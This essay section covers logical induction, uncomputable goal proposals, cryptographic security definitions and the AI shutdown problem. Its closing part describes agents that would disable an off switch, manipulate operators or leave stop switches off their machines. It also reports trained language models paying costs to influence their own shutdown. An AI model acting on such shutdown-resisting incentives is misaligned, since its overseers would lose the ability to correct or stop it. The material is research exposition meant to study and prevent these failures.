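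This restriction makes it possible to prove that a computable logical inductor exists:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. Each day, add one more to the active group.
2. Limit how much each active trader can lose, and combine them all into one large trader, with smaller weights for those further down the list.
3. On day *n*, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist.

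The combined trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

Unlike Pareto optimality, this criterion rules out many reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that researchers have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm for only two, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and every run takes a very long time. A logical inductor will learn to expect one of these three outputs long before each run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that no method can have all 17 properties, because some conflict.

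The algorithm, however, is far too slow to use, and no one can compute how long to wait for a good answer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take an arbitrary provable sentence and give a day by which its price will be close to $1 and stay there. Such an algorithm could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible.

The criterion also constrains only long-run behavior. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every sentence at zero for the first billion days. As with the claims about infinitely many swans, no finite record of prices can confirm or refute that a market meets the criterion. Showing that it does requires a proof based on how the market works.

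Researchers still draw on logical induction to study agents that can read each other's code. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A real FairBot can do only a limited search for a proof, and it learns nothing useful if the search ends without one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that logical induction could help by letting an agent estimate the probability of cooperation while it is still looking for a proof.

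### Giving the machine an uncomputable goal

Some researchers have proposed giving an AI a goal that nobody can compute. In 2012, for example, Paul Christiano published a formalization of what philosophers call indirect normativity. His formula uses detailed brain data to identify a particular person. It then describes a simulation in which this person has immense time and computing power to decide what the AI should value. The AI's goal is the utility function the person finally writes down.

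Nobody could run this simulation, but the AI wouldn't need to. A chess program can try to win without knowing the true value of every position. Similarly, the AI could guess that the simulated person would object to human extinction, and act on that guess. Logical induction provides a theory of how a reasoner can make such guesses about calculations it can't carry out.

Orthogonal, a research group founded in 2023, pursued a similar idea. Its leading candidate for a formal goal was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Suppose a researcher receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. QACI's formula locates the question file in a mathematical model of the world, replaces it with a different question, and calculates what answer the researcher would have saved. The AI's goal is built from such answers.

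Orthogonal argued that a goal should consist entirely of mathematics, because a goal stated in human concepts might change its meaning as the AI learns and develops new concepts. The group wanted to find a formula that would lead to good actions if an agent with unlimited computing power pursued it, and then design a real AI that pursued the same formula well enough. It did not think this was likely to work, but thought it was more likely to work than the alternatives.

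The formula in each proposal may be exact, but nobody can run it to check whether it picks out the intended person or file rather than something else that fits the same data. Christiano later described one way it could pick out the wrong thing. Some short programs might simulate worlds containing intelligent beings, who could work out that someone was using the universal prior and try to influence the result.

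Neither proposal has become a way of building AI. Christiano turned to methods for training real systems, such as iterated amplification, in which a person uses copies of an AI to help train a better one. Orthogonal's plan still needs an AI that takes a formula as its goal and reliably pursues it. AI companies train their models on examples and feedback, which do not give a model such a formula.

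### The dispute over MIRI's approach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, defended this kind of work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). The essay is a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but have not discovered Newton's laws. A mathematician is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. A critic objects that real rockets face wind and have engines that can fail. The mathematician agrees, but replies that nobody knows where to point a rocket even without those problems. Yudkowsky thought alignment was at a similar stage because researchers lacked the basic concepts needed to discuss practical designs properly.

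In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, asked its technical advisors and several academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and compared the output it reviewed to what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had praised the work on logical induction.

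In *Realism about rationality* (2018), AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned an underlying assumption of much of this work, that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists. Momentum in physics has such a theory and a short, exact definition. Evolutionary fitness is also a real and useful concept, but what makes an organism fit depends on countless details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, idealized definitions may reveal little about actual minds.

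AIXI and logical induction provide evidence on both sides. Garrabrant and colleagues derived ten desirable properties from a single criterion, as one would hope if a simple theory existed. AIXI's definition is equally short, but its recommendations depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Chess programs descend from Shannon's search, whereas large language models became capable without anyone deriving them from AIXI. This counts against the idea that engineers need an unbounded solution to build a capable system. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose concern was whether anyone could choose such a system's goals.

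In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Later that year, it parted ways with the team that had continued its theoretical work. MIRI had concluded that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it began to argue for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. It did not say that unbounded analysis had been a mistake.

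## Writing a definition that attackers can be measured against

MIRI's researchers defined ideal reasoners by assuming unlimited computing power. Cryptographers define security against attackers with limited resources, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break almost any practical cipher by trying every key. Nobody can confirm that a given cipher meets such a definition, yet these definitions have shaped the encryption that websites and Wi-Fi networks use today.

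### Defining privacy before building a cipher

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers designed a scheme, waited for someone to break it, repaired it and waited again. The only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Phillip Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, began instead with a definition of privacy. They then built an encryption scheme and proved that it met the definition, assuming a certain problem in number theory is hard.

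Earlier designers had mostly tried to stop attackers from recovering a whole message. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared this to hiding your face behind a handkerchief. Your mother would still recognize you, and strangers could still see your height and hair color. Similarly, a cipher might protect random numbers but not English sentences, or hide a message as a whole while revealing parts of it. In a poker game played over the telephone with encrypted cards, a cipher that revealed only each card's suit would ruin the game.

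Their criterion, semantic security, requires that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext (its encrypted form), they could also efficiently compute without it. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali explain this by comparing two games. In the first, the attacker guesses a fact about a randomly chosen message without seeing its ciphertext. In the second, the attacker chooses which fact to guess and sees the ciphertext before guessing. The scheme is semantically secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better with the ciphertext than without it.

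Suppose a general sends the message "east" 70% of the time and "west" 30% of the time. Someone who always guesses "east" will be right 70% of the time without intercepting anything. Semantic security requires only that intercepting the ciphertext not raise the success rate noticeably above 70%.

Goldwasser and Micali gave another definition, which requires that no feasible adversary can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. They proved that every scheme that meets it is semantically secure. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that these two definitions and a very different one by Andrew Yao are equivalent. This is some evidence that all three capture the same underlying idea of privacy, one that does not depend on a particular choice of wording.

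### Why encryption had to become random

Semantic security ruled out the public-key ciphers of the time, including RSA, because they always turned the same message into the same ciphertext. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. An attacker who suspected that the general had sent "east" could therefore encrypt "east" with the published key and see whether the result matched the intercepted ciphertext. To meet the definition, a cipher had to use random choices, so that each message had many possible ciphertexts.

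Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n* along with a suitable number *y*. The sender picks a random number *x*. To encrypt a 0, the sender divides *x*² by *n* and sends the remainder. To encrypt a 1, the sender does the same with *y* · *x*².

With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and *y* can be 6. A sender who picks *x* = 2 encrypts 0 as 4 and 1 as 24. A sender who picks *x* = 10 encrypts 0 as 23 and 1 as 61. The recipient decrypts the number by dividing it by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means 0, because these are the remainders that squares leave, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means 1. Anyone can factor 77, but when *n* has many hundreds of digits, nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without knowing the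 primes.

This scheme made messages much longer, since it encrypted every bit as a number as long as *n*. But it showed that a cipher could meet the definition if the number theory problem is hard.

*Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) explains that cryptographers wrongly came to believe that all secure encryption must be random, even when the sender and recipient share a secret key. Programmers, however, routinely fail to generate good random bits. From 2000, Rogaway and several colleagues developed a definition in which the encryption algorithm makes no random choices but takes an extra input called a nonce, a value such as a counter that the sender never uses twice with the same key. If the sender repeats a message, the new nonce changes the ciphertext. An attacker can't encrypt guesses and compare them with the ciphertext without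 the secret key. Randomness had seemed necessary only because cryptographers assumed that the only inputs to encryption were a key and a message.

### The parts of a definition

Rogaway builds a cryptographic definition in steps. He first fixes the syntax, the type of object the definition is about. He then specifies what the adversary may do (the model) and what counts as winning (the goal). Finally, he defines the adversary's advantage, a number that measures how well it does.

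Rogaway illustrates this with the pseudorandom generator, which Manuel Blum, Micali and Yao defined in the early 1980s. Its syntax covers any function that turns a string of *n* bits, the seed, into a longer string of *N* bits, for example with *n* = 100 and *N* = 200. The syntax doesn't require the output to look random, so a function that ignores its seed and always returns 200 zeros is a pseudorandom generator, though a very bad one. Rogaway advises writers always to separate what an object is from how good it is, because they have to define the object before they can define what it should achieve.

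In the model, the adversary is a program called a distinguisher. It can press a button as often as it likes, and each time it receives a 200-bit string. In game 1, each string comes from running the generator on a fresh random seed. In game 0, each string is truly random. The distinguisher's goal is to work out which game it is in, and it outputs 1 for game 1 or 0 for game 0. Its advantage is

Adv = Pr[it outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[it outputs 1 in game 0]

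The subtraction removes credit for lucky guessing. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 is right every time in game 1, but it also outputs 1 every time in game 0, so its advantage is 0.

A distinguisher can detect the generator that returns 200 zeros by pressing the button once and outputting 1 if the string is all zeros. It always outputs 1 in game 1. In game 0, it does so only if 200 random bits are all zero, which has probability 2^(−200). Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2^(−200), almost the maximum. The table compares this with other cases.

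| Generator | When the distinguisher outputs 1 | Probability in game 1 | Probability in game 0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 200 zeros | The string is all zeros | 1 | 2^(−200) | 1 − 2^(−200) |
| Returns the seed twice | The two halves match | 1 | 2^(−100) | 1 − 2^(−100) |
| Any | Always | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any | Some seed produces the string | 1 | At most 2^(−100) | At least 1 − 2^(−100) |

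The definition applies to a method of producing strings, not to a single string, because a short program can recognize any fixed string, however random it looks. The generator therefore needs a random seed.

### Why no test can confirm security

The last row of the table shows that no generator is safe from every distinguisher. A program can run the generator on all 2^100 seeds and check whether the string it received is among the results, but at a trillion seeds per second this would take about 40 billion years. A useful criterion must therefore require only that no feasible distinguisher has a significant advantage.

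This criterion makes a universal claim, so tests can show that it isn't met but can't show that it is. A proof could cover every feasible distinguisher, but nobody knows how to write one without assuming that some problem is hard.

The difficulty involves P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. One such problem is finding out whether any seed produces a given string, since anyone who is given the right seed can check it by running the generator. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time program could solve this problem for any generator without being given the seed, which would break the generator. So a proof that even one generator is secure against all polynomial-time programs would also prove that P does not equal NP.

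In 1984, Goldwasser and Micali noted that complexity theorists had not proved even a very weak lower bound on the time needed to solve any natural NP-complete problem. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin described what a solution could mean for encryption in *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not by itself show that a generator is secure, because it might show only that some problems are hard in rare cases, and a generator must resist attack for almost all seeds.

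We also have reason to expect such proofs to be difficult. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if strong pseudorandom generators exist, a large class of proof methods cannot separate P from NP, because any such proof could be used to break the generators.

For now, as before 1982, people trust a cipher partly because skilled attackers have failed to break it. New attackers can quickly change that judgment. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organizations to immediately upgrade their encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies added that recent AI advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

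### Polynomial time or a number

The criterion for generators still doesn't specify which distinguishers count as feasible or how much advantage counts as significant. Cryptographers fill in these details in two ways.

The older approach, asymptotic security, defines security by what happens as the seed gets longer, so the generator must accept seeds of every length *n*. A distinguisher is feasible if its running time grows at most polynomially with *n*. Its advantage is negligible if, for every constant *c*, it eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* and stays there. For example, 2^(−*n*) is negligible but 1/*n*^10 is not. The generator is secure if every feasible distinguisher has a negligible advantage.

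Asymptotic security is a yes-or-no criterion, but like the logical induction criterion, it constrains only long-run behavior. An asymptotically secure generator can output all zeros for every seed shorter than a billion bits.

In concrete security, which Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularized, theorems state how much advantage an attacker with given resources could have. The approach leaves "feasible" and "significant" undefined and does not classify any scheme as secure. The people who use a scheme decide how much risk to accept.

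Take CBC-MAC, a widely used method for computing a short tag that shows a message came from someone who knows a secret key. It uses a block cipher, which scrambles blocks of *b* bits under the key. An attacker obtains the tags of *q* messages, each *m* blocks long, and then tries to forge the tag of another message of the same length. Bellare, Joe Kilian and Rogaway proved that the attacker's chance of success can exceed the advantage of a similarly fast attack on the block cipher by at most

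2*m*²*q*² / 2^*b*

The standard block cipher, AES, has 128-bit blocks, so a one-kilobyte message contains 64 blocks, or 2^6. With a billion such messages, or about 2^30, the formula gives 2 · 2^12 · 2^60 / 2^128 = 2^(−55), as Rogaway reports. That is about one chance in 36 million billion. With DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, the same amount of data gives 2^11. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Asymptotic security can't be used directly to compare the two ciphers, because both have fixed block sizes.

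Rogaway argues that the early choice of asymptotic security shaped the whole field. Its founders came from complexity theory, where researchers often treat all polynomials as equally good. They asked which kinds of cryptographic object could exist if others did, and many of their constructions were too slow to use. They also neglected block ciphers, which did not fit a definition based on growing lengths. Theorists studied how to build something like a block cipher from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, whereas the designers of Unix needed a one-way function and built it from a block cipher.

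Theorists and practitioners went to different conferences and mostly ignored each other. When Rogaway and Bellare joined IBM after graduate school, they found that their colleagues used definitions and proofs in papers but relied on intuition for real products. The two decided to write definitions that fit the ciphers people actually used.

Rogaway, the source of this history, promoted concrete security but does not blame the gap entirely on asymptotic definitions. Many fields have such a gap, and an experienced reader can usually extract a concrete bound from an asymptotic proof. The best evidence for Rogaway's view is CBC-MAC, which standards bodies had adopted without a proof that it worked. Rogaway and Bellare at first thought a proof was impossible because block ciphers have a fixed size, but they were able to write one once they defined security as a number.

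### Authenticated encryption and the NSA's cipher

Definitions can also help people find attacks. Authenticated encryption keeps a message private and lets the recipient detect forgeries. Practitioners had wanted this for decades, but nobody defined it until about 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason is that nobody noticed anything was missing. Cryptographers already had one definition for private encryption and another for tags that detect forgery, so they assumed a designer could simply use both.

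Some ways of combining encryption and authentication fail. For example, a designer might encrypt a message and attach a tag computed from the original text. If the tagging method uses no randomness, identical messages will have identical tags, so an eavesdropper can see that the sender has repeated a message.

In the definition Rogaway describes, the adversary chooses messages and nonces and receives the ciphertexts. It may not reuse a nonce. It wins if it can tell the ciphertexts apart from random strings or produce a new ciphertext that the recipient would accept as genuine.

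Soon after the first definitions appeared, Charanjit Jutla published a scheme that achieved both goals at nearly the speed of encryption alone. In 2001, the NSA proposed its own fast scheme, dual counter mode, as a US standard. *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours* (Barreto, 2001) reported that the agency had spent 18 months developing it.

Rogaway's comments on the proposal, which survive in a collection of emails from Wagner, Barreto and Shea (2001), describe how to break it. Dual counter mode divides a message into blocks and encrypts each block *P* as

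*C* = E(*P* ⊕ *y*) ⊕ *y*

E is a block cipher with a secret key, and *y* is a secret mask that depends on the nonce and on the block's position. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ, so applying ⊕ twice with the same string changes nothing. Rogaway noticed that for half of all keys, changing the nonce from 0 to 1 changes the first mask from *y* to *y* ⊕ 2. An adversary can exploit this with two requests:

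1. It asks for the encryption of a block containing the number 0, with nonce 0. The result is E(*y*) ⊕ *y*.
2. It asks for the encryption of a block containing the number 2, with nonce 1. The result is E(2 ⊕ *y* ⊕ 2) ⊕ *y* ⊕ 2, which equals E(*y*) ⊕ *y* ⊕ 2.

The second result is the first with a single bit flipped. Two random 128-bit strings would be related this way with probability 2^(−128). An adversary that looks for this pattern therefore has an advantage of about 1/2, whereas a good scheme would keep it close to 0. Rogaway also showed how to forge ciphertexts. Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner independently found that the scheme protected neither privacy nor authenticity, and argued that it was not worth repairing. The NSA withdrew it on August 9, about five weeks after the date on the proposal.

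Rogaway, who claims no special skill at breaking ciphers, credits the attack to knowing the definition. This is plausible, because the definition lets the adversary choose any nonces it has not used before, which naturally leads a reader to try two related ones. But the attackers had other advantages too. Dual counter mode was, according to Rogaway's comments, identical to Jutla's scheme except for two changes, and Rogaway had recently helped design a fast scheme for the same purpose. Rogaway's estimate of how long the attack took has also shrunk over time, from less than a day in the 2004 essay to a couple of hours in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) and minutes in *An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019).

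The definition still affects practice. A later version also requires encryption to protect against tampering with information that must stay readable, such as the address on a packet of internet data. TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures connections to websites, allows only this kind of encryption.

### Definitions that are too weak or too strong

Rogaway recommends looking for missing definitions in what practitioners already do. At IBM, colleagues kept asking about Kerberos, a system for proving one's identity over a network, but none of them could explain exactly what problem it solved. Rogaway and Bellare later defined part of that problem, in which two parties want to agree on a temporary secret, called a session key, while an attacker controls every message between them.

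In Bellare and Rogaway's definition, the adversary can read, alter and delay messages, and can learn the keys of other sessions. It then picks a session, receives either that session's key or a random string, and guesses which it got. The definition has to exclude trivial wins, such as asking for the chosen session's key, but excluding too much lets bad protocols pass. A 1995 version barred the adversary from making any more requests after it received the key or random string. Charles Rackoff soon showed that a protocol could meet this version and still be unsafe for some uses of the key. Removing the restriction solved the problem.

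Every policy met the criterion of Pareto optimality, but a definition can also be so strong that nothing meets it. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short digest of, say, 160 bits. Designers want it to be infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of strings with the same digest. If they require that no efficient program outputs a collision, every hash function fails. There are twice as many 161-bit strings as 160-bit digests, so some pair of these strings must collide, and a very short program prints that pair. The requirement rules out that program even if nobody knows which one it is.

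Theorists usually avoid this problem by considering a large family of hash functions and picking one at random, so that no single program can contain a collision for each of them. Rogaway objects that real hash functions are not families. He prefers to keep the single function and change the theorems so that each gives an explicit procedure for turning an attack on a scheme into a collision. Anyone who had such an attack could then use it to find a collision.

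Rogaway recommends simple, pessimistic definitions for basic components such as block ciphers. Under the standard definition, a block cipher is secure if an adversary who can see the encryption of any blocks it chooses still cannot tell the cipher from a random one-to-one matching of inputs to outputs. Few real attackers have so much freedom, but more realistic definitions have so far been less useful. AES appears to meet the standard definition, and designers who rely on that definition can write simple proofs about many different schemes.

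Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they find interesting things to say with it. This test measures usefulness better than correctness. OAE1 quickly became a popular definition, but Rogaway later criticized it as wrong. Even a good definition leaves things out. The usual ones treat computation as purely mathematical, but real chips take time, use power and emit radiation. Someone who measures a chip's power use may therefore learn its secret key, even if no attack that the definition covers would succeed.

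## Using a list of requirements to rule out designs for safe shutdown

Rogaway could attack the NSA's cipher on paper because he knew which definition it had to meet. AI researchers have similarly used a list of requirements to reject designs for an agent that lets people switch it off.

A chess program can't stop anyone from switching it off, but an agent that plans and acts in the world might disable its off switch or talk its operators out of using it. It would have a reason to do so for almost any goal, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The paper studies a small part of this problem, an agent with a single shutdown button.

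### Five requirements

The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected score according to a utility function, *U*. The programmers start with two functions. *U*ₙ scores normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. They must combine these into a *U* that meets five requirements:

1. *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
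2. *U* gives it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. *U* gives it no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. *U* gives it a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes *U*ₙ.

The third requirement matters because an agent that wanted to be off might do harm on purpose, so that people would press the button.

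No test of a real agent can confirm the second requirement, because it covers every way of preventing a button press, including ones the testers have not imagined. But if someone proposes an exact *U*, anyone can invent a situation, calculate what the agent would do in it, and rule out the design if the agent would violate a requirement.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task, 1 for shutting down when its button is pressed, and 0 for ignoring a press. If there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button, the agent's expected reward is 5.5. If it loses 1 by disabling the button, it can get 9 for certain, so it disables the button and breaks requirement 2. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 gives the agent an incentive to get the button pressed, which breaks requirement 3.

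Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to balance the two cases. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. A very capable AI could simply take control of the detonator, so he wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives a compensating payment if someone presses the button:

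compensation = (expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses) − (expected *U*ₛ if someone presses)

Here that is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Disabling the button would leave it with 9. After a press, the agent keeps the 9 whatever it does, so it gets 10 if it shuts down and 9 if it refuses. The design therefore meets requirement 1. It also meets requirement 5 on one reading, because until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a *U*ₙ maximizer that believes nobody will press it.

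But the design fails requirement 4. Suppose the agent is building a digging machine. Adding a stop switch would delay the work slightly and reduce the value of the task to 9.9. The programmers want the switch, so *U*ₛ gives −100 if someone presses the button and the machine keeps digging.

| | Machine with a stop switch | Machine without one |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| *U*ₛ if someone presses | 1 | −100 |
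| Compensation | 8.9 | 110 |
| Total if someone presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, however large it is, so the agent leaves out the switch to gain a tenth of a point.

The design also breaks requirements 2 and 3, in a less obvious way. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10 and the compensation is 9. After tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 1 + 9 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks requirement 3. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it, which breaks requirement 2.

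Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem. The missing stop switch is harder to fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a *U*ₙ maximizer before a press won't give up anything to keep its machines stoppable. The list doesn't specify how much the agent should give up to preserve shutdown, and without that, requirements 4 and 5 conflict.

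Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer that agents have an incentive to protect, and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In hostile ones, other forces may be strong enough to break it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, gives up requirement 3 and proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. Such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

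### Three theorems about useful agents

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents would interfere with a button. In his model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent's choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed.

The first theorem is that an agent that meets six conditions will always try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and will always try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does. The main step in the proof is that trying to prevent a press moves probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

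An agent could still leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two outcomes. The second theorem shows that this is rare for a useful agent whose preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or values both equally. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it values 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run equally, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. By the same reasoning, it can value each short run equally with at most one long run. The agent must therefore have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

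According to the third theorem, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a loss to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather find 2 facts today and 6 tomorrow than 3 today and 4 tomorrow. Suppose it would also rather find 3 today and 4 tomorrow than find 3 today and then shut down. It must then prefer the first option to the last, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. If it preferred shutdown instead, a similar argument shows that it would sometimes give up facts to cause shutdown. A more patient agent will give up more to influence the button.

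Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone must therefore be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley considers each condition in turn.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens if a designer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which others are available | Utility indifference drops it, with the problems above |
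| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | The agent can't think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button | Might help, but nobody could be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | Probably doesn't help |
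| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Probably doesn't help |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of what it prefers | The agent can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness (second and third theorems only) | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or values both equally | Thornley's proposed way out |

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

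Someone may have no preference between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse. If they valued the jobs exactly equally, an extra dollar of salary for teachers would make them prefer teaching. If it doesn't, their preferences are incomplete.

Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather find 5 facts than 4 in a short run, and likewise in a long run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. If it used resources to delay shutdown, it would find fewer facts at each length, and would gain only a change in the length of the run, which it has no preference about. Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would plausibly not use resources to resist shutdown.

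In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents for the behavior they would expect from these preferences, because nobody can inspect a trained agent's preferences directly. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. This encourages it to choose between lengths at random and to collect as many coins as it can whichever length it chooses.

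Two scores measure the result. Neutrality is

−Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that splits 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. For usefulness, the coins collected at each length are divided by the most that any agent could expect to collect at that length, and the results are averaged using the same probabilities. The agents in the grids learned to be both neutral and useful.

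*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural network agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In new test environments, the neural network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with the default training, depending on the learning algorithm. The paper also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred.

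| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks much better than the first because a choice with a probability of 30% is rarely the most likely one. If the trained Qwen model sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still pay to influence shutdown about 30% of the time, whereas an agent with the intended preferences would never do so.

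Neutrality can also reduce how many coins an agent collects. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usefulness score ignores what an agent loses by choosing a short game. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that always plays the long game can collect 100 coins, while a fully neutral agent averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

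### Ranking the agent's goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the utility function but divides it into five parts, which he calls heads. In his basic game, an assistant can act immediately and disable the off switch, propose an action and wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The heads, in order of priority, are:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting immediately or switching off.
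2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for actions that change what it could achieve on a range of other goals, as irreversible actions tend to do.
5. The task itself, with a limited score.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these. The weights must be far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation. For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the caution penalty is either 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that waits but does as badly as possible on everything else gets 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. One that acts without waiting gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible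 effects, and pursues the task only within these limits.

The proof works because the most important head directly rewards waiting. The assistant therefore never acts without approval, and much depends on the person approving. In one of Nayebi's examples, every action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the human always approves, so the assistant does harm even though it meets the requirements.

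Real systems would have to learn the heads from data, so Nayebi also proves a version that allows for errors. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most 7/3 times a combined error term, so an error of 0.03 gives at most 7%. The theorem requires the learned utility to be close to the true one in every possible history of the game, which no set of tests can confirm. The abstract instead describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which a developer could estimate from a sample.

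Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection to penalties for deception. An agent that still wants to mislead its programmers will look for a way that the definition of deception doesn't cover. An agent that maximizes learned heads might similarly find cases where the heads are wrong. Nayebi answers that what remains is an ordinary machine learning problem, which better data and evaluation can reduce.

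The guarantee for many rounds is weaker. Adjusting the weights alone can't meet its conditions if the agent values a reward in the next round at half or more of the same reward now. An agent below that limit would value a reward ten rounds away at less than a thousandth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for more patient agents. The bound on the chance of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For an agent below the same limit, 20 rounds multiply the error term by more than a million. Thornley's third theorem also shows a conflict between patience and safe shutdown, using a different argument.

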